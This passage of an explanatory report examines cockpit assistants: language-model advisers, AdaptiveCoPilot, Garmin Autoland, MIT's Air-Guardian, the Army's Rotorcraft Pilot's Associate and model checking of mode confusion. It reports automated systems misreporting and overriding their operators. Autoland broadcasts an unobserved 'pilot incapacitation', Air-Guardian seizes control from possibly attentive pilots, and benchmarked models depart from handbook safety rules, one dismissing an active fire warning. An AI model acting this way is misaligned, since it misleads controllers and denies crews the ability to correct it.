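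The comparison with LISA also reflects differences other than the use of a language model. LISA received live data from the simulator and gave warnings unprompted, while the language model had only a description of the aircraft and the two airports and responded only to questions. A pilot who did not notice that the engine was turning at 2,500 revolutions per minute, instead of at least 2,650, had no reason to ask about it. LeRAAT has live data, but it too would depend on the pilot to ask if a loss of power did not trigger a warning.

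LISA had a further advantage, because it draws on accident reports and the researchers modelled both flights on real accidents. Every group flew with an assistant, so the experiment cannot show whether the language model was better or worse than having no assistant.

### Prompts chosen by a language model

AdaptiveCoPilot uses a language model to decide how to guide a pilot through a checklist. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested it with eight licensed pilots, who prepared a virtual-reality Black Hawk helicopter for flight. Sensors on the forehead measured blood oxygen in the brain, and separate software used the readings to estimate whether the pilot was overloaded. Microsoft's Phi-3 model then chose between text, speech and a ghostly hand pointing at the next control, and decided how much detail to give.

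Each pilot also worked with a paper checklist alone and with prompts in a random form. With AdaptiveCoPilot, the sensors more often indicated a suitable load on working memory, but the pilots made about 55 per cent more errors than with paper (p = 0.023). They made about as many errors when the form of the prompts was random, so the prompts themselves may have caused the extra errors. Wen and colleagues suggest that the pilots became complacent.

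The researchers claim in their summary that pilots finished faster with AdaptiveCoPilot, but their analysis found no significant difference (p = 0.30 compared with paper). *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claim in its review of cockpit assistants, so readers may see it without the caveat.

The system also had trouble tracking what the pilot had done. It signalled errors the pilot had not made, at a rate of about 5 per cent, and the researchers excluded these false alarms from their count. It told one pilot what to do next but not which step had gone wrong.

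Even so, most pilots spoke well of the assistant. One said, "It was like it knew what I needed right at that moment." The study had only eight pilots, and preparing a helicopter on the ground is very different from choosing an airport in flight. But the result is a good reason not to judge an assistant by how helpful pilots find it.

### How current models perform

LeRAAT, AdaptiveCoPilot and the Telluride experiment all used models from 2024. More recent tests have newer models but no pilots.

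*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) tested 12 models on emergencies in two types of light aircraft. The model reads simulated instruments and operates switches while an imaginary pilot flies. A run succeeds only if the model completes the whole procedure without breaking a safety rule from the aircraft's handbook. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6 per cent of runs, but it succeeded on all three attempts in only 53.4 per cent of the tasks. It broke a safety rule in fewer than 3 per cent of runs, and most of its failures came from leaving steps out.

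The researchers examined four other models in detail and found that several gave the same plausible reasons for departing from the handbook. These shared mistakes were concentrated in four kinds of emergency, where GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent on a set of comparison tasks. The mistakes resemble the flap error, in which a general rule overrode a particular aircraft's requirements. In another case, Alibaba's qwen3.7-max concluded that an active electrical-fire warning was probably left over from a fire already out.

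The models in this test did not have the handbook's emergency procedures, which an adviser like LeRAAT would search. Retrieval should prevent some of these errors, though it did not prevent the one at Telluride.

Notices often leave out what a pilot needs to know. *NOTAM-Evolve* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of approach lights with a reduced length of 300 metres. Software needs airport data and an international rule to work out what kind of lighting remains. The paper's method combines such data with further training. On a collection of 10,000 notices, it raised accuracy by 30.4 percentage points over the original model, with an answer counted as correct only if every field was right.

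A correct set of fields can still omit something important. The same group points out in *Knots* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) that automated systems focused on common fields often miss rare but critical details, such as a mention of snow that implies a contaminated runway.

Models can also invent numbers when they write about the weather. In *AFDBench*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write the discussions that US forecasters publish with their forecasts. Training raised the model's score for fidelity to the weather data from 0.881 to 0.940, which is still not a perfect match.

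*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested general aviation knowledge with 300 multiple-choice questions, of which GPT-5.5 answered 82.7 per cent correctly as of June 2026. Aviation professionals scored about 95 per cent in a small, informal quiz. Most of the questions concern regulations and ground operations, and the researchers found errors in their own answer key.

None of these tests covers METARs, TAFs or the choice of a diversion airport. Current models appear to have no published scores on those tasks, which are central to a diversion adviser's job.

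### Whether conversation repairs a misunderstanding

The best argument for a language model is that a crew can tell it something its designers left out. In the Hanover experiment, pilots could edit the assistant's criteria but could not add one for traffic. With a language model, a pilot could type that half of Hamburg's flights were heading for Hanover and ask for a new recommendation. A captain could also explain that she uses "passenger comfort" to mean catching connections, not avoiding turbulence.

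This argument is based on how the software works. None of the published experiments counted how often pilots found and corrected a misunderstanding by talking to a language model. The crew also should not count the model's agreement after a correction as a second source. If the pilot mentions the traffic and the model then recommends Berlin because Hanover is busy, it is repeating the pilot's information, which it has no traffic data to check.

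The argument against answering in prose is that a fluent paragraph can hide a missing value that a table would show as an empty cell. The flap advice gives this argument some support, because the pilots asked the right question and accepted a wrong answer. But only two pilots received that advice, and nobody has tested whether the same error in a table would have misled them less.

Conversation also takes time, and it can correct misunderstandings only if the crew keeps asking questions. Many of the pilots in the language-model group at Telluride gave up on the model after a few questions, and many complained that its answers were too long.

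On present evidence, the case against is somewhat stronger, because at least one documented failure supports it. A designer could reduce the risk by showing the manual passage and the time of the weather report beside each answer, so the crew can check the source without asking another question.

### Products announced by late 2026

Few of the cockpit products that companies have announced are conversational advisers. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) describes three products for general aviation: Merlin Pilot, a virtual safety pilot that its maker wants to develop into an autonomous pilot; Daedalean's PilotEye, which uses cameras to detect hazards such as other aircraft; and PlaneDNA, which analyses maintenance records. FlightGlobal reports that Reliable Robotics signed a $174 million deal with the US Air Force in August 2025 to supply, for testing, a system that automates all phases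 of flight in a Cessna Caravan.

European researchers have also flown a research system called the "Introductory Digital Co-Pilot" in simulated emergencies with people on board, according to DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*. The announcement does not describe it as a language-model adviser.

Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, is developing a tool with Eclipse Aerospace that transcribes air traffic control messages and extracts the important information. Such a tool could give an adviser like LeRAAT information it now lacks, such as a controller's report that Billund airport has closed. But if the tool transcribed the airport's name incorrectly, the adviser's data would include a false closure that the crew had never heard of.

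## When the machine judges the pilot: Autoland, Air-Guardian and the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and an emergency system called Garmin Autoland took control and landed it safely near Denver. Autoland broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated, but both pilots were awake. This error was about the crew, whereas the planners in the diversion experiments lacked facts about weather or traffic.

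Software cannot directly observe a pilot's condition or intentions, so designers rely on indirect evidence. Autoland uses cabin pressure as a sign that the crew may be unconscious. Air-Guardian, a research prototype from MIT, compares where the pilot is looking with the parts of the image that most affect a neural network's output. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a US Army system of the 1990s, inferred a helicopter crew's intentions from the way they flew. Of the three, only the Army's system displayed its inference and let the crew correct it by pressing a button.

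### A loss of pressure after leaving Aspen

The two pilots were alone on board. They were flying to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, according to Niles in *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)*. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said in a statement quoted by FlightGlobal that the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Garmin's Autoland and its Emergency Descent Mode, which takes the aircraft down to thicker air, then engaged automatically.

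Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a button. It also starts by itself in some cases, such as when Emergency Descent Mode has been on for a sustained period, according to the trade publication The Air Current. Starting automatically makes sense because a pilot without oxygen at 23,000 feet may have only minutes before losing the ability to fly. Garmin's inspiration was a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew before it crashed, killing all six people on board.

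However, low cabin pressure shows only that the pilots might be incapacitated. Let p be the probability that they are. The software should take over if p times the harm from leaving an incapacitated crew alone is greater than (1 − p) times the harm from taking over from a healthy one. If the first harm is 1,000 times the second, the software should take over whenever p is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. The design could therefore be right even if most activations involved healthy pilots.

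The same probability would not justify announcing that the pilots are incapacitated. It would have been accurate to report that the cabin had lost pressure, that an automatic landing was under way and that the pilots' condition was unknown. Instead, Autoland's automated radio calls used the words "pilot incapacitation". The operator blamed these calls for the false reports, and at least one local news story, KOAA's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated tech*, repeated the claim as fact. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, fire officials said that nobody needed medical treatment.

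### What the controllers heard

Controllers had some reason to accept the message. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. A controller who receives an automated report of incapacitation and cannot reach the crew will naturally assume that nobody on board can fly the aircraft.

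The crew did speak on the radio at least once. Max Trescott, a pilot flying nearby, recorded one of the King Air's pilots saying that they could communicate only on 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency. Another voice on the radio said that they could not switch without cancelling Autoland. Flying's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* also cites a CBS Colorado report that the pilot told air traffic control about the pressure problem. The accounts do not establish when he did so, or whether the controllers handling the flight understood that he could still take over.

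That information could have mattered on the approach, because Autoland cannot break off a landing and climb away, a maneuver called a go-around. If a vehicle had strayed onto the runway, a controller who knew the pilots were alert could have told them to take control, while one who thought they were unconscious might have tried only to move the vehicle.

The assumption of incapacity also affected what happened after touchdown. Bristol Groundschool's *Autoland in Practice* points out that Autoland stops the aircraft and shuts down the engines so that emergency services can approach safely. A healthy crew would normally taxi clear of the runway.

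### Why the pilots left it on

The operator says the pilots chose to leave Autoland engaged because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. It also mentions the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function". The pilots could keep the automatic landing with its message and radio restrictions, or cancel everything and fly by hand.

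Their choice is open to reasonable criticism. The flight manual supplement limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, though the FAA says this includes partial incapacitation. The regulators also accepted lower reliability than they require of the automatic landing systems on airliners, which have two or three copies of critical equipment. Garmin had argued that the flight would probably end badly anyway without a pilot able to fly, but this doesn't apply to an aircraft with two healthy pilots.

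The operator cites the captain's legal authority to depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires. It also says the pilots were ready to take over, but their ability to supervise Autoland depended on knowing how it could fail. The Air Current found that the manual supplement describes Autoland only in general terms and does not mention that it cannot go around. The crew may therefore have had an incomplete understanding of Autoland while it was treating them as incapacitated. The safe landing does not show whether leaving Autoland on was wise, because one success is weak evidence of a system's reliability.

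Most of what is known about the pilots' reasons comes from their employer. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its account. *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that the aircraft flew to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet the day after the landing. That is low enough to fly without a pressurized cabin, which fits the operator's account but does not prove it. The FAA said it was investigating, but no investigation report appears to have come out by early October 2026.

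### How Autoland picks an airport

When Autoland starts, it first holds the wings level and the speed steady, or climbs if there is high ground nearby. Meanwhile, it calculates where to land, using fixed facts such as runway length and width, and changing ones such as wind and rain, which it receives by data link. It then flies the route, lands and brakes to a stop.

Autoland does not learn from past flights. Garmin wanted an algorithm that people could explain, and The Air Current describes the system as deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same result. Like the hand-tuned scoring function that ranked Hanover first, Autoland can still choose badly if its weather data are old or its designers left out an important factor.

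In Colorado, Autoland chose the airport the crew was already flying to. The event therefore did not test what healthy pilots would do if they wanted the automatic landing but disagreed with Autoland's choice of airport. About 1,700 aircraft now have the system, so such a disagreement may well occur. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, said the company was learning from the event. Garmin had designed a touchscreen that lets passengers talk to controllers without touching the flight controls, but had thought less about what a conscious pilot would need.

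### Two maps of attention

Air-Guardian was meant to detect when the pilot was not attending to the right thing and step in before the aircraft got into danger. *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2022) describes the guardian, a neural network trained to imitate expert flying. It receives the same pictures as the pilot and calculates its own control commands. The pilot normally has control, but the guardian takes over if its attention differs too much from the pilot's.

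For the pilot, an eye tracker records which part of the picture the person is looking at. This gives the pilot's attention map.

For the network, the researchers calculate a saliency map, which weights each pixel by how strongly it influences the command the network outputs. Their method, VisualBackProp, follows every path from a pixel through the network to the output. It multiplies the strengths of the signals along each path, adds up the products for all the paths and scales the total by the pixel's brightness or colour value. The network's "attention" is a figure of speech, because the network processes the whole picture at once.

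The researchers reduce each map to a single point, its weighted centre:

centre = sum of (weight × position) / sum of weights

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the picture is 100 units wide. The network gives 80 per cent of the weight to a waypoint at position 60 and 20 per cent to a canyon wall at position 10. Its centre is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50. If the threshold is 20 units, a pilot looking at position 55 keeps control, because the difference is only 5. A pilot looking at the wall is 40 units away, so the guardian takes over. (The paper's printed equation has the two outcomes reversed, but the text makes the intended rule clear.)

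The design also allows the final command to combine the pilot's and the guardian's, with adjustable weights. In the simulator experiment, however, control switched completely from one to the other.

### A canyon and a camping chair

Six people with no training in the task flew a simulated aircraft through a canyon with a joystick, collecting stars at waypoints and avoiding obstacles. Each flew ten rounds with Air-Guardian and ten without it.

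| Simulator result | Person alone | With guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 46% | 23% |
| Average reward | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Yin and colleagues report p = 0.0004 for the difference in collisions. Treating each round as a separate trial gives a weaker result, p ≈ 0.01, and even this overstates the certainty, because ten rounds by the same person are not fully independent. The guardian probably still reduced collisions in this game.

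But the experiment does not show that comparing attention caused the improvement. The guardian was trained on two hours of expert flying, while the participants were beginners, so handing it control at random moments might also have helped. Testing this would have required rounds with the same amount of intervention at random times, and rounds flown by the guardian alone. Untrained participants were chosen because the guardian was no better than a professional pilot. With professionals, switching control at the wrong moments could easily have made the results worse.

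In a second experiment, six people flew a real drone towards a red camping chair, eight times with the guardian and eight times without. With the guardian, the average maximum speed fell from 1.56 to 1.10, and the average maximum distance from a straight path fell from 1.03 to 0.86 (the paper gives no units). The difference in speed was highly significant, but the one in distance was borderline (p = 0.05).

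In at least some of the drone tests, the researchers used the saliency map of a second network, trained to imitate a pilot, as the "pilot's" attention map instead of eye-tracker data. If the person at the controls flew differently from the pilot in the training data, the guardian could respond to a lapse of attention that had not happened.

### When the same gaze means different things

Gaze does carry information about flying. In *Visual Attention Prediction Improves Performance of Autonomous Drone Racing Agents* (2022), a network learned to predict where human drone pilots would look. Controllers that used these predictions flew better in a simulated race than controllers that used only images. This supports the idea that skilled pilots look at things that matter for control, but it does not show that someone who looks at the same things understands them.

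Looking is mostly a matter of perception, the first of Endsley's three levels of situational awareness. An eye tracker would have shown the Flight Planning Testbed's pilots looking at the right storm, including those who gave little thought to whether it might move.

The two maps also leave out what a person intends to do about an object. Suppose a pilot and the guardian both focus on a rock in the canyon. The pilot misjudges the distance and turns towards the rock, while the guardian's command is to turn away. Their attention maps match, so the pilot keeps control. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee safety if the system does not check the pilot's commands when the maps match.

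A mathematical proof in the paper's appendix does not close this gap. It treats each attention map as a slope, meaning how much a command changes when the picture changes, but gaze position does not measure that slope. Even if it did, a pilot could respond to every change exactly as the guardian does and still always steer ten degrees too far left. Their commands would then never agree, even though their slopes were identical.

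Reducing the maps to their centres can also penalise a pilot for looking at a real obstacle. Suppose the network gives equal weight to two obstacles, at positions 20 and 80. The centre of its map is 50. A pilot looking at the obstacle at 80 is 30 units away and loses control to Air-Guardian under the earlier threshold, while a pilot staring at the empty space at 50 matches perfectly. Yin and colleagues chose a type of network whose saliency map tends to highlight a single goal, and say that other networks would need additional measures.

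A difference in attention may also mean that the pilot has noticed something the network missed. The researchers observed that the human pilots based their decisions mainly on their surroundings, while the guardian also gave weight to the waypoints. A pilot watching a nearby wall could therefore register as distracted, though the wall might be the more urgent concern. If the guardian took control at that moment, it would interrupt the person best placed to avoid the wall.

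The pilot also needs to know when the guardian takes control. MIT News' *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* reports feedback that an indicator, such as a bar, might make this clearer. Without one, a pilot could move the joystick and wonder why the aircraft did not respond.

### Limiting commands without judging attention

A safety system can check the aircraft's state instead of inferring what the pilot is thinking. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of such a system on a modified F-16 in September 2024. It limited commands for roll and for the force the aircraft generates when it pulls up or pushes down. The system passed all 14 test points, including ones in which the pilot tried to break the limits.

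The method uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the aircraft is safe and reaches zero at the safety limit. The closer the number gets to zero, the more slowly the software lets it fall, wherever the pilot is looking. In a simplified example, the number is the height above a minimum altitude, and the aircraft may lose at most 10 per cent of that height each second. It can then descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the minimum, but at no more than 20 feet per second when it is 200 feet above.

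This avoids taking control from a pilot who is looking at a wall for a good reason. But it works only if the software has accurate data on the limit. Yin and colleagues point out that an aircraft navigating by camera may have no measurement of its distance to obstacles, and that the pilot's gaze might reveal a problem before the aircraft gets close to one. Their approach could therefore be useful for early alerts, since a mistaken alert would do much less harm than an unnecessary change of control.

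### What an Apache crew was trying to do

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had the harder task of inferring a crew's intentions. The US Army spent about $80 million on the programme, which was designed to help two-person crews in attack and scout helicopters handle large amounts of information. It grew out of the Air Force's Pilot's Associate programme of the 1980s. Both relied on explicit knowledge about missions and tasks rather than a network trained on data.

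*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes the part of the system that adjusted the displays. This part used a model of the mission that listed the tasks the crew might perform and the conditions for starting and ending each one. The planned tasks went into the model before take-off. During the flight, the software compared the crew's actions and outside events with that plan. If the crew's behaviour fitted a template for another task, the software changed its record of what the crew was doing.

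For example, suppose someone on the ground shoots at the helicopter with a rifle, which the sensors cannot detect. The pilot swerves, turns the weapons towards the source and talks on the radio. This pattern matches a task called "actions on contact", the crew's response to an unexpected enemy. The software infers that the crew has met a threat and changes the displays. It can bring up a sensor page, replace navigation symbols with information about threats and zoom in on the surrounding area.

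A crew that had noticed the threat but decided to fly past it could produce a similar pattern. The software would then identify every manoeuvre correctly but misread the crew's intention, and remove navigation symbols the crew still needed.

The designers therefore put four small buttons with text displays on each pilot's instrument panel. One showed the current phase of the mission, and the other three showed the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the software. A pilot who saw the wrong task could press the button and select another. The software then adjusted the displays to suit the corrected task.

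This differs from HAIKU's triangle, on which the crew states its aims before the planner proposes a route. The Army's crews had to notice when the inference was wrong, but otherwise did not have to say anything.

### Eight pilots and more than 90 flight tests

In February and March 1998, four two-pilot crews tested the associate in a full mission simulator. Each pilot had about 11 hours of training in the simulator and 14 in the classroom. Every crew flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions, half with the associate and half with only the advanced sensors and other equipment it managed. The researchers varied the order of the full missions to reduce the effect of practice.

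| Measure after full missions | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognised "actions on contact" when appropriate, from 1 (never) to 5 (always) | 4.15 |
| Triggered it when the crew meant to continue past threats, same scale | 2.40 |
| Usefulness of the four-button display, from 1 to 5 | 4.0 to 4.4 |
| Workload score with the associate | 46 |
| Workload score without it | 57 |

The pilots thought the software frequently recognised the task but raised false alarms somewhere between "seldom" and "now and then". These are opinions, not counts of correct and incorrect inferences, and they cover only one task because the simulator version did not infer any others. Recognising a dozen tasks would have been harder, since several might begin with the same manoeuvre.

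The reduction in workload was statistically significant (p < 0.05). The pilots also rated themselves more effective on several mission tasks with the associate, but their answers to a separate question about their performance showed no significant difference. Miller and Hannen were still analysing the objective performance data. The pilots found the system helpful, but these results don't show whether they understood the battlefield better.

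The pilots could turn off any display function, but all eight left every function on during the full missions. Miller and Hannen suggest that predictable behaviour and the four-button display may have made occasional mistakes easier to tolerate. That is plausible, but they had no version without the buttons for comparison, and some pilots complained that they had too little training to use the buttons.

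Miller and Hannen, writing before the flight tests, planned to reduce false alarms during deliberate attacks in time for them. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) reports that the programme ended with a year of flights in a modified Apache and that the system went through more than 90 flight tests. The tests show that the system could operate in a real helicopter, but the paper gives no scores from them, so it is unclear how often the system inferred the right task or how often crews corrected it.

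The later paper is more cautious about inference. Miller and Dorneich advise designers, "Beware relying too heavily on inferred operator state or intent." Miller had worked on associate systems for 17 years, and the two recall that pilots often refused to use such systems in realistic settings unless they could control or override them. They name Clippy, the animated assistant in Microsoft Office, as the most widely used relative of these systems, since it also tried to infer what people wanted to do.

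They also warn about measuring a person's mental load with sensors on the body, as AdaptiveCoPilot did with blood oxygen in the brain. If the software takes over a difficult task because the pilot is overloaded, the pilot's load falls and the sensor then indicates that the pilot can cope. If the software responds by handing the task back, the overload returns. To avoid this, the software has to account for how difficult the task would be without its help.

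### Making corrections possible

The three systems gave crews very different means of dealing with a wrong inference.

| System | What the crew could see | How the crew could correct it | Cost of a wrong inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoland | That the system had taken control | Cancel everything, or speak on the emergency frequency | Controllers think nobody can fly, and a healthy crew has limited use of the radio |
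| Air-Guardian | No clear indication of a change of control | Look closer to the centre of the network's map | An attentive pilot loses control, or a mistaken one keeps it |
| Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate | The inferred tasks, in words | Select another task, or turn functions off | Needed information disappears from the display |

The Army's system gave its crew the best way to correct it, although its mistakes mainly affected the displays. Those mistakes could still be serious in combat, and a crew under fire may not have time to check four buttons. Air-Guardian most needs a quick way for the pilot to object, because its mistakes can take effect immediately through the controls.

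Garmin could add a "pilot alert" button to Autoland that changes the radio message about the pilots and frees the radios without cancelling the landing. But a pilot short of oxygen can feel well while making poor decisions, and a frightened passenger might press the button by mistake. Autoland should therefore broadcast only that someone on board reports being alert. A controller could then talk to that person and judge from the answers whether the aircraft has a pilot who can take over.

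## Computing the difference between the machine's model and the pilot's

In a NASA simulator study, the captain of an MD-88 set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet, but a late change of vertical mode cancelled the level-off and the aircraft climbed to about 5,500 feet. Everett Palmer of NASA described the case in 1995. Rushby (2002) showed in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* that a computer can find such mismatches by comparing a description of the autopilot with a description of what pilots expect it to do.

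Model reconciliation, a later method from research on planning software, compares the software's model with a person's to determine what the software should explain. It can pick out the two facts a crew needs from a longer list. But the original form assumes the machine's model is correct, so it can also produce explanations that contradict what a crew correctly believes. Newer versions let people correct the machine, but no published test of them appears to have involved pilots.

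### "Oops, it didn't arm"

Twenty-two airline crews flew two-hour missions in the study, and this was one of five cases in which an aircraft missed its altitude. The crew had broken off an approach and levelled at 2,100 feet when they were cleared to climb to 5,000. The captain entered 5,000 feet, which armed the autopilot to level off there, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. At 4,000 feet he pressed a button that made the autopilot hold a set airspeed instead.

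Three seconds later, the autopilot switched by itself to ALT CAP, a mode that brings the aircraft smoothly onto its new altitude. It also disarmed the level-off, which ALT CAP now handled. A tenth of a second after the switch, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This took the autopilot out of ALT CAP, leaving nothing to stop the climb.

Passing 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed altitude hold. He was still wrong about the cause. The level-off had armed, but he had cancelled it by turning the wheel. The only sign that turning the wheel could now cancel the level-off was a small display window that changed from "ALT" to blank.

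This is mode confusion, in which a system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. The captain had the right altitude and aim but misunderstood what the wheel would do at that moment.

### Two descriptions of one autopilot

*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) describes the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as state machines, which list the states something can be in and the rules for how each event moves it from one state to another. The pilot's model is a reasonable one in which the vertical mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and the level-off stays on until the aircraft reaches its target altitude or the pilot switches it off.

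| Event | Pilot's mental model | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses the altitude button | Level-off switches on or off | Level-off arms or disarms |
| Pilot selects a climb mode | Only the manner of climbing changes | The manner of climbing changes, and ALT CAP ends if it was on |
| Aircraft gets near the set altitude | Nothing changes | If the level-off is armed, ALT CAP starts and the level-off disarms |
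| Aircraft reaches the set altitude | It levels off if the level-off is on | It levels off if ALT CAP is on or the level-off is armed |

The next table puts the same events through both.

| Step | Pilot expects a level-off | Autopilot's state | Aircraft will level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb in vertical speed mode | No | Vertical speed, not armed | No |
| Arm the level-off | Yes | Vertical speed, armed | Yes |
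| Get near 5,000 feet | Yes | ALT CAP, not armed | Yes |
| Select vertical speed again | Yes | Vertical speed, not armed | No |

At the third step the two descriptions already differ, because the pilot's has no ALT CAP. This does no harm, since both still predict that the aircraft will level off. A mental model can safely leave out details that don't change its predictions. At the fourth step the predictions differ, so the aircraft's behavior will surprise the pilot.

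A model checker is a program that finds such sequences without anyone thinking of them first. Rushby gave one called Murphi the rules for both sides and a condition that should always hold: the pilot expects a level-off exactly when the autopilot has it armed or is in ALT CAP. Murphi starts from the initial state, applies every possible event, and does the same from each new state it reaches. If the condition fails, it prints the events that led there. If it runs out of new states, it has covered every possible sequence, however long.

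The search can finish because the model leaves out exact heights and speeds. With four vertical modes, a level-off that is armed or not, and a pilot who expects it or not, there are at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Murphi found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds on a computer of the time. Test pilots in a simulator are much closer to real crews than the model is, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby recommends using both the search and simulator tests. He says he does not know whether his rules match the real MD-88 autopilot, so his analysis demonstrates the method but doesn't prove anything about the aircraft.

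### Repairs that caused new surprises

Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already found the flaw by hand, and proposed keeping the level-off armed until the aircraft reached the target altitude. When Rushby added this repair to his model, Murphi found another mismatch. If the pilot armed the level-off and then pressed altitude hold, the repaired autopilot disarmed the level-off, but the pilot still expected it to be armed. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this, though they had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals.

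Rushby undid that part of the repair, and Murphi found a third problem. A pilot who pressed the altitude button again during ALT CAP would think the level-off was cancelled, but the aircraft would still level off. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during ALT CAP, and Murphi found no more mismatches.

This last change also altered the pilot's model, so the button now does nothing during ALT CAP there either. A real pilot who did not know about the exception could press the button and expect the climb to continue, so the clean result applies only to pilots who have learned the exception.

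Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that reverses what the pilot remembers. He added a light showing whether the level-off was armed, and assumed that the pilot checked it before every action. With the light, the pilot's actions no longer led to surprises. But the model does not account for timing. In the simulator, the display window went blank only a tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel, too short a time for anyone to read it and stop.

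*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined model checking with a simulation that includes time. *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking* (Lüttgen and Carreno, 1999) describes how NASA's Langley Research Center also used model checking to look for mode confusion in a flight guidance system.

### Someone has to write down the pilot's model

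A model checker can compare the two models only if both are written down. Engineers can take the autopilot's rules from its design, but nobody can read a pilot's mental model directly. Rushby and colleagues suggest writing a generic one from training material, since the aim is to find traps in the design, not to describe a particular pilot.

Pilots' models of the automation vary a good deal. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which automation behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19 to 86 per cent across the events. A generic model that describes well-informed pilots could miss surprises that affect most of the others. Designers could reduce this risk by comparing the machine's model with several plausible pilot models, including mistaken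 ones.

Rushby suggests other comparisons that avoid guessing what is in a pilot's head. An airline could write the operating manual as a state machine and check it against the aircraft. It could also check a mental model suited to an Airbus A320 against the rules of an A340 to find out what pilots need to learn when they change aircraft. These checks would not show whether a busy pilot recalls the right model in time.

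### An explanation as a set of changes

An autopilot's rules stay the same from flight to flight, so engineers can look for mismatches with pilots' understanding of them before anyone flies. But when a crew is choosing where to divert, many of its differences with the planner concern that day's facts, and there may be too many to discuss. Model reconciliation is a way to calculate which ones matter.

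*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) represents the planner's and the listener's models as lists of statements about the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The planner's plan has the lowest total cost in its own model, but may not in the listener's. An explanation is a set of changes to the listener's model that brings the plan closer to having the lowest cost in that model.

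An explanation is complete if, after the changes,

cost of the planner's plan = lowest cost of any plan in the listener's model.

A complete explanation must show the listener that the plan would work and why no alternative is better. It is minimal if no smaller set of changes to the listener's model is complete.

In an example with invented numbers, a planner and a crew each score three airports, and a lower score is better. They disagree about three facts, and the planner is right about all of them.

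| Airport | Machine's cost | Crew's cost | What the crew does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | The runway is closed (+30) |
| B | 25 | 40 | The storm has passed (−15) |
| C | 37 | 32 | The flight there is slower (+5) |

The planner recommends B, while the crew prefers A. With three facts there are eight possible sets of changes:

| The crew learns | A | B | C | Crew's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
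| Nothing | 20 | 40 | 32 | A |
| A is closed | 50 | 40 | 32 | C |
| The storm at B has passed | 20 | 25 | 32 | A |
| C is slower | 20 | 40 | 37 | A |
| A is closed, C is slower | 50 | 40 | 37 | C |
| The storm has passed, C is slower | 20 | 25 | 37 | A |
| A is closed, the storm has passed | 50 | 25 | 32 | B |
| All three facts | 50 | 25 | 37 | B |

If the crew hears only about the closure, it switches from A to C, and if it hears only the news about the storm, it stays with A. Together they make B the best choice, so the two facts are the minimal complete explanation. The planner doesn't need to mention that C is slower.

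The remaining difference could matter later. Suppose B closes, and A reopens with a delay that makes its cost 35. The crew would choose C, which they estimate at 32, but the planner would choose A, because it calculates C's cost as 37. A minimal explanation brings the crew and the planner to agree on one decision without making their models match.

New information can also undo an explanation. Suppose the planner's 37 for C includes a tailwind (−15) and a long approach (+15), and the crew knows about neither. The two cancel out, so the explanation still works. If the crew then hears about the tailwind from a controller, C drops to 17 in their model and beats B, although the planner's figures have not changed. Mentioning the long approach as well would prevent this. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if it stays complete no matter which of the remaining differences the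 listener learns about.

### How much a minimal explanation saves

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method on standard planning puzzles, using models from which they had randomly deleted statements. In a puzzle about a rover, the two models differed in ten ways, but the explanation needed to include only one or two of them. In a delivery puzzle with five differences, it needed to include four or all five.

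The search could also be slow. For one block-stacking puzzle, finding a minimal explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. The main difficulty is finding the best plan again after each possible set of changes. A planner that ranks a fixed list of airports by adding up costs would not have this problem, because it could check all eight sets of changes in the example almost instantly.

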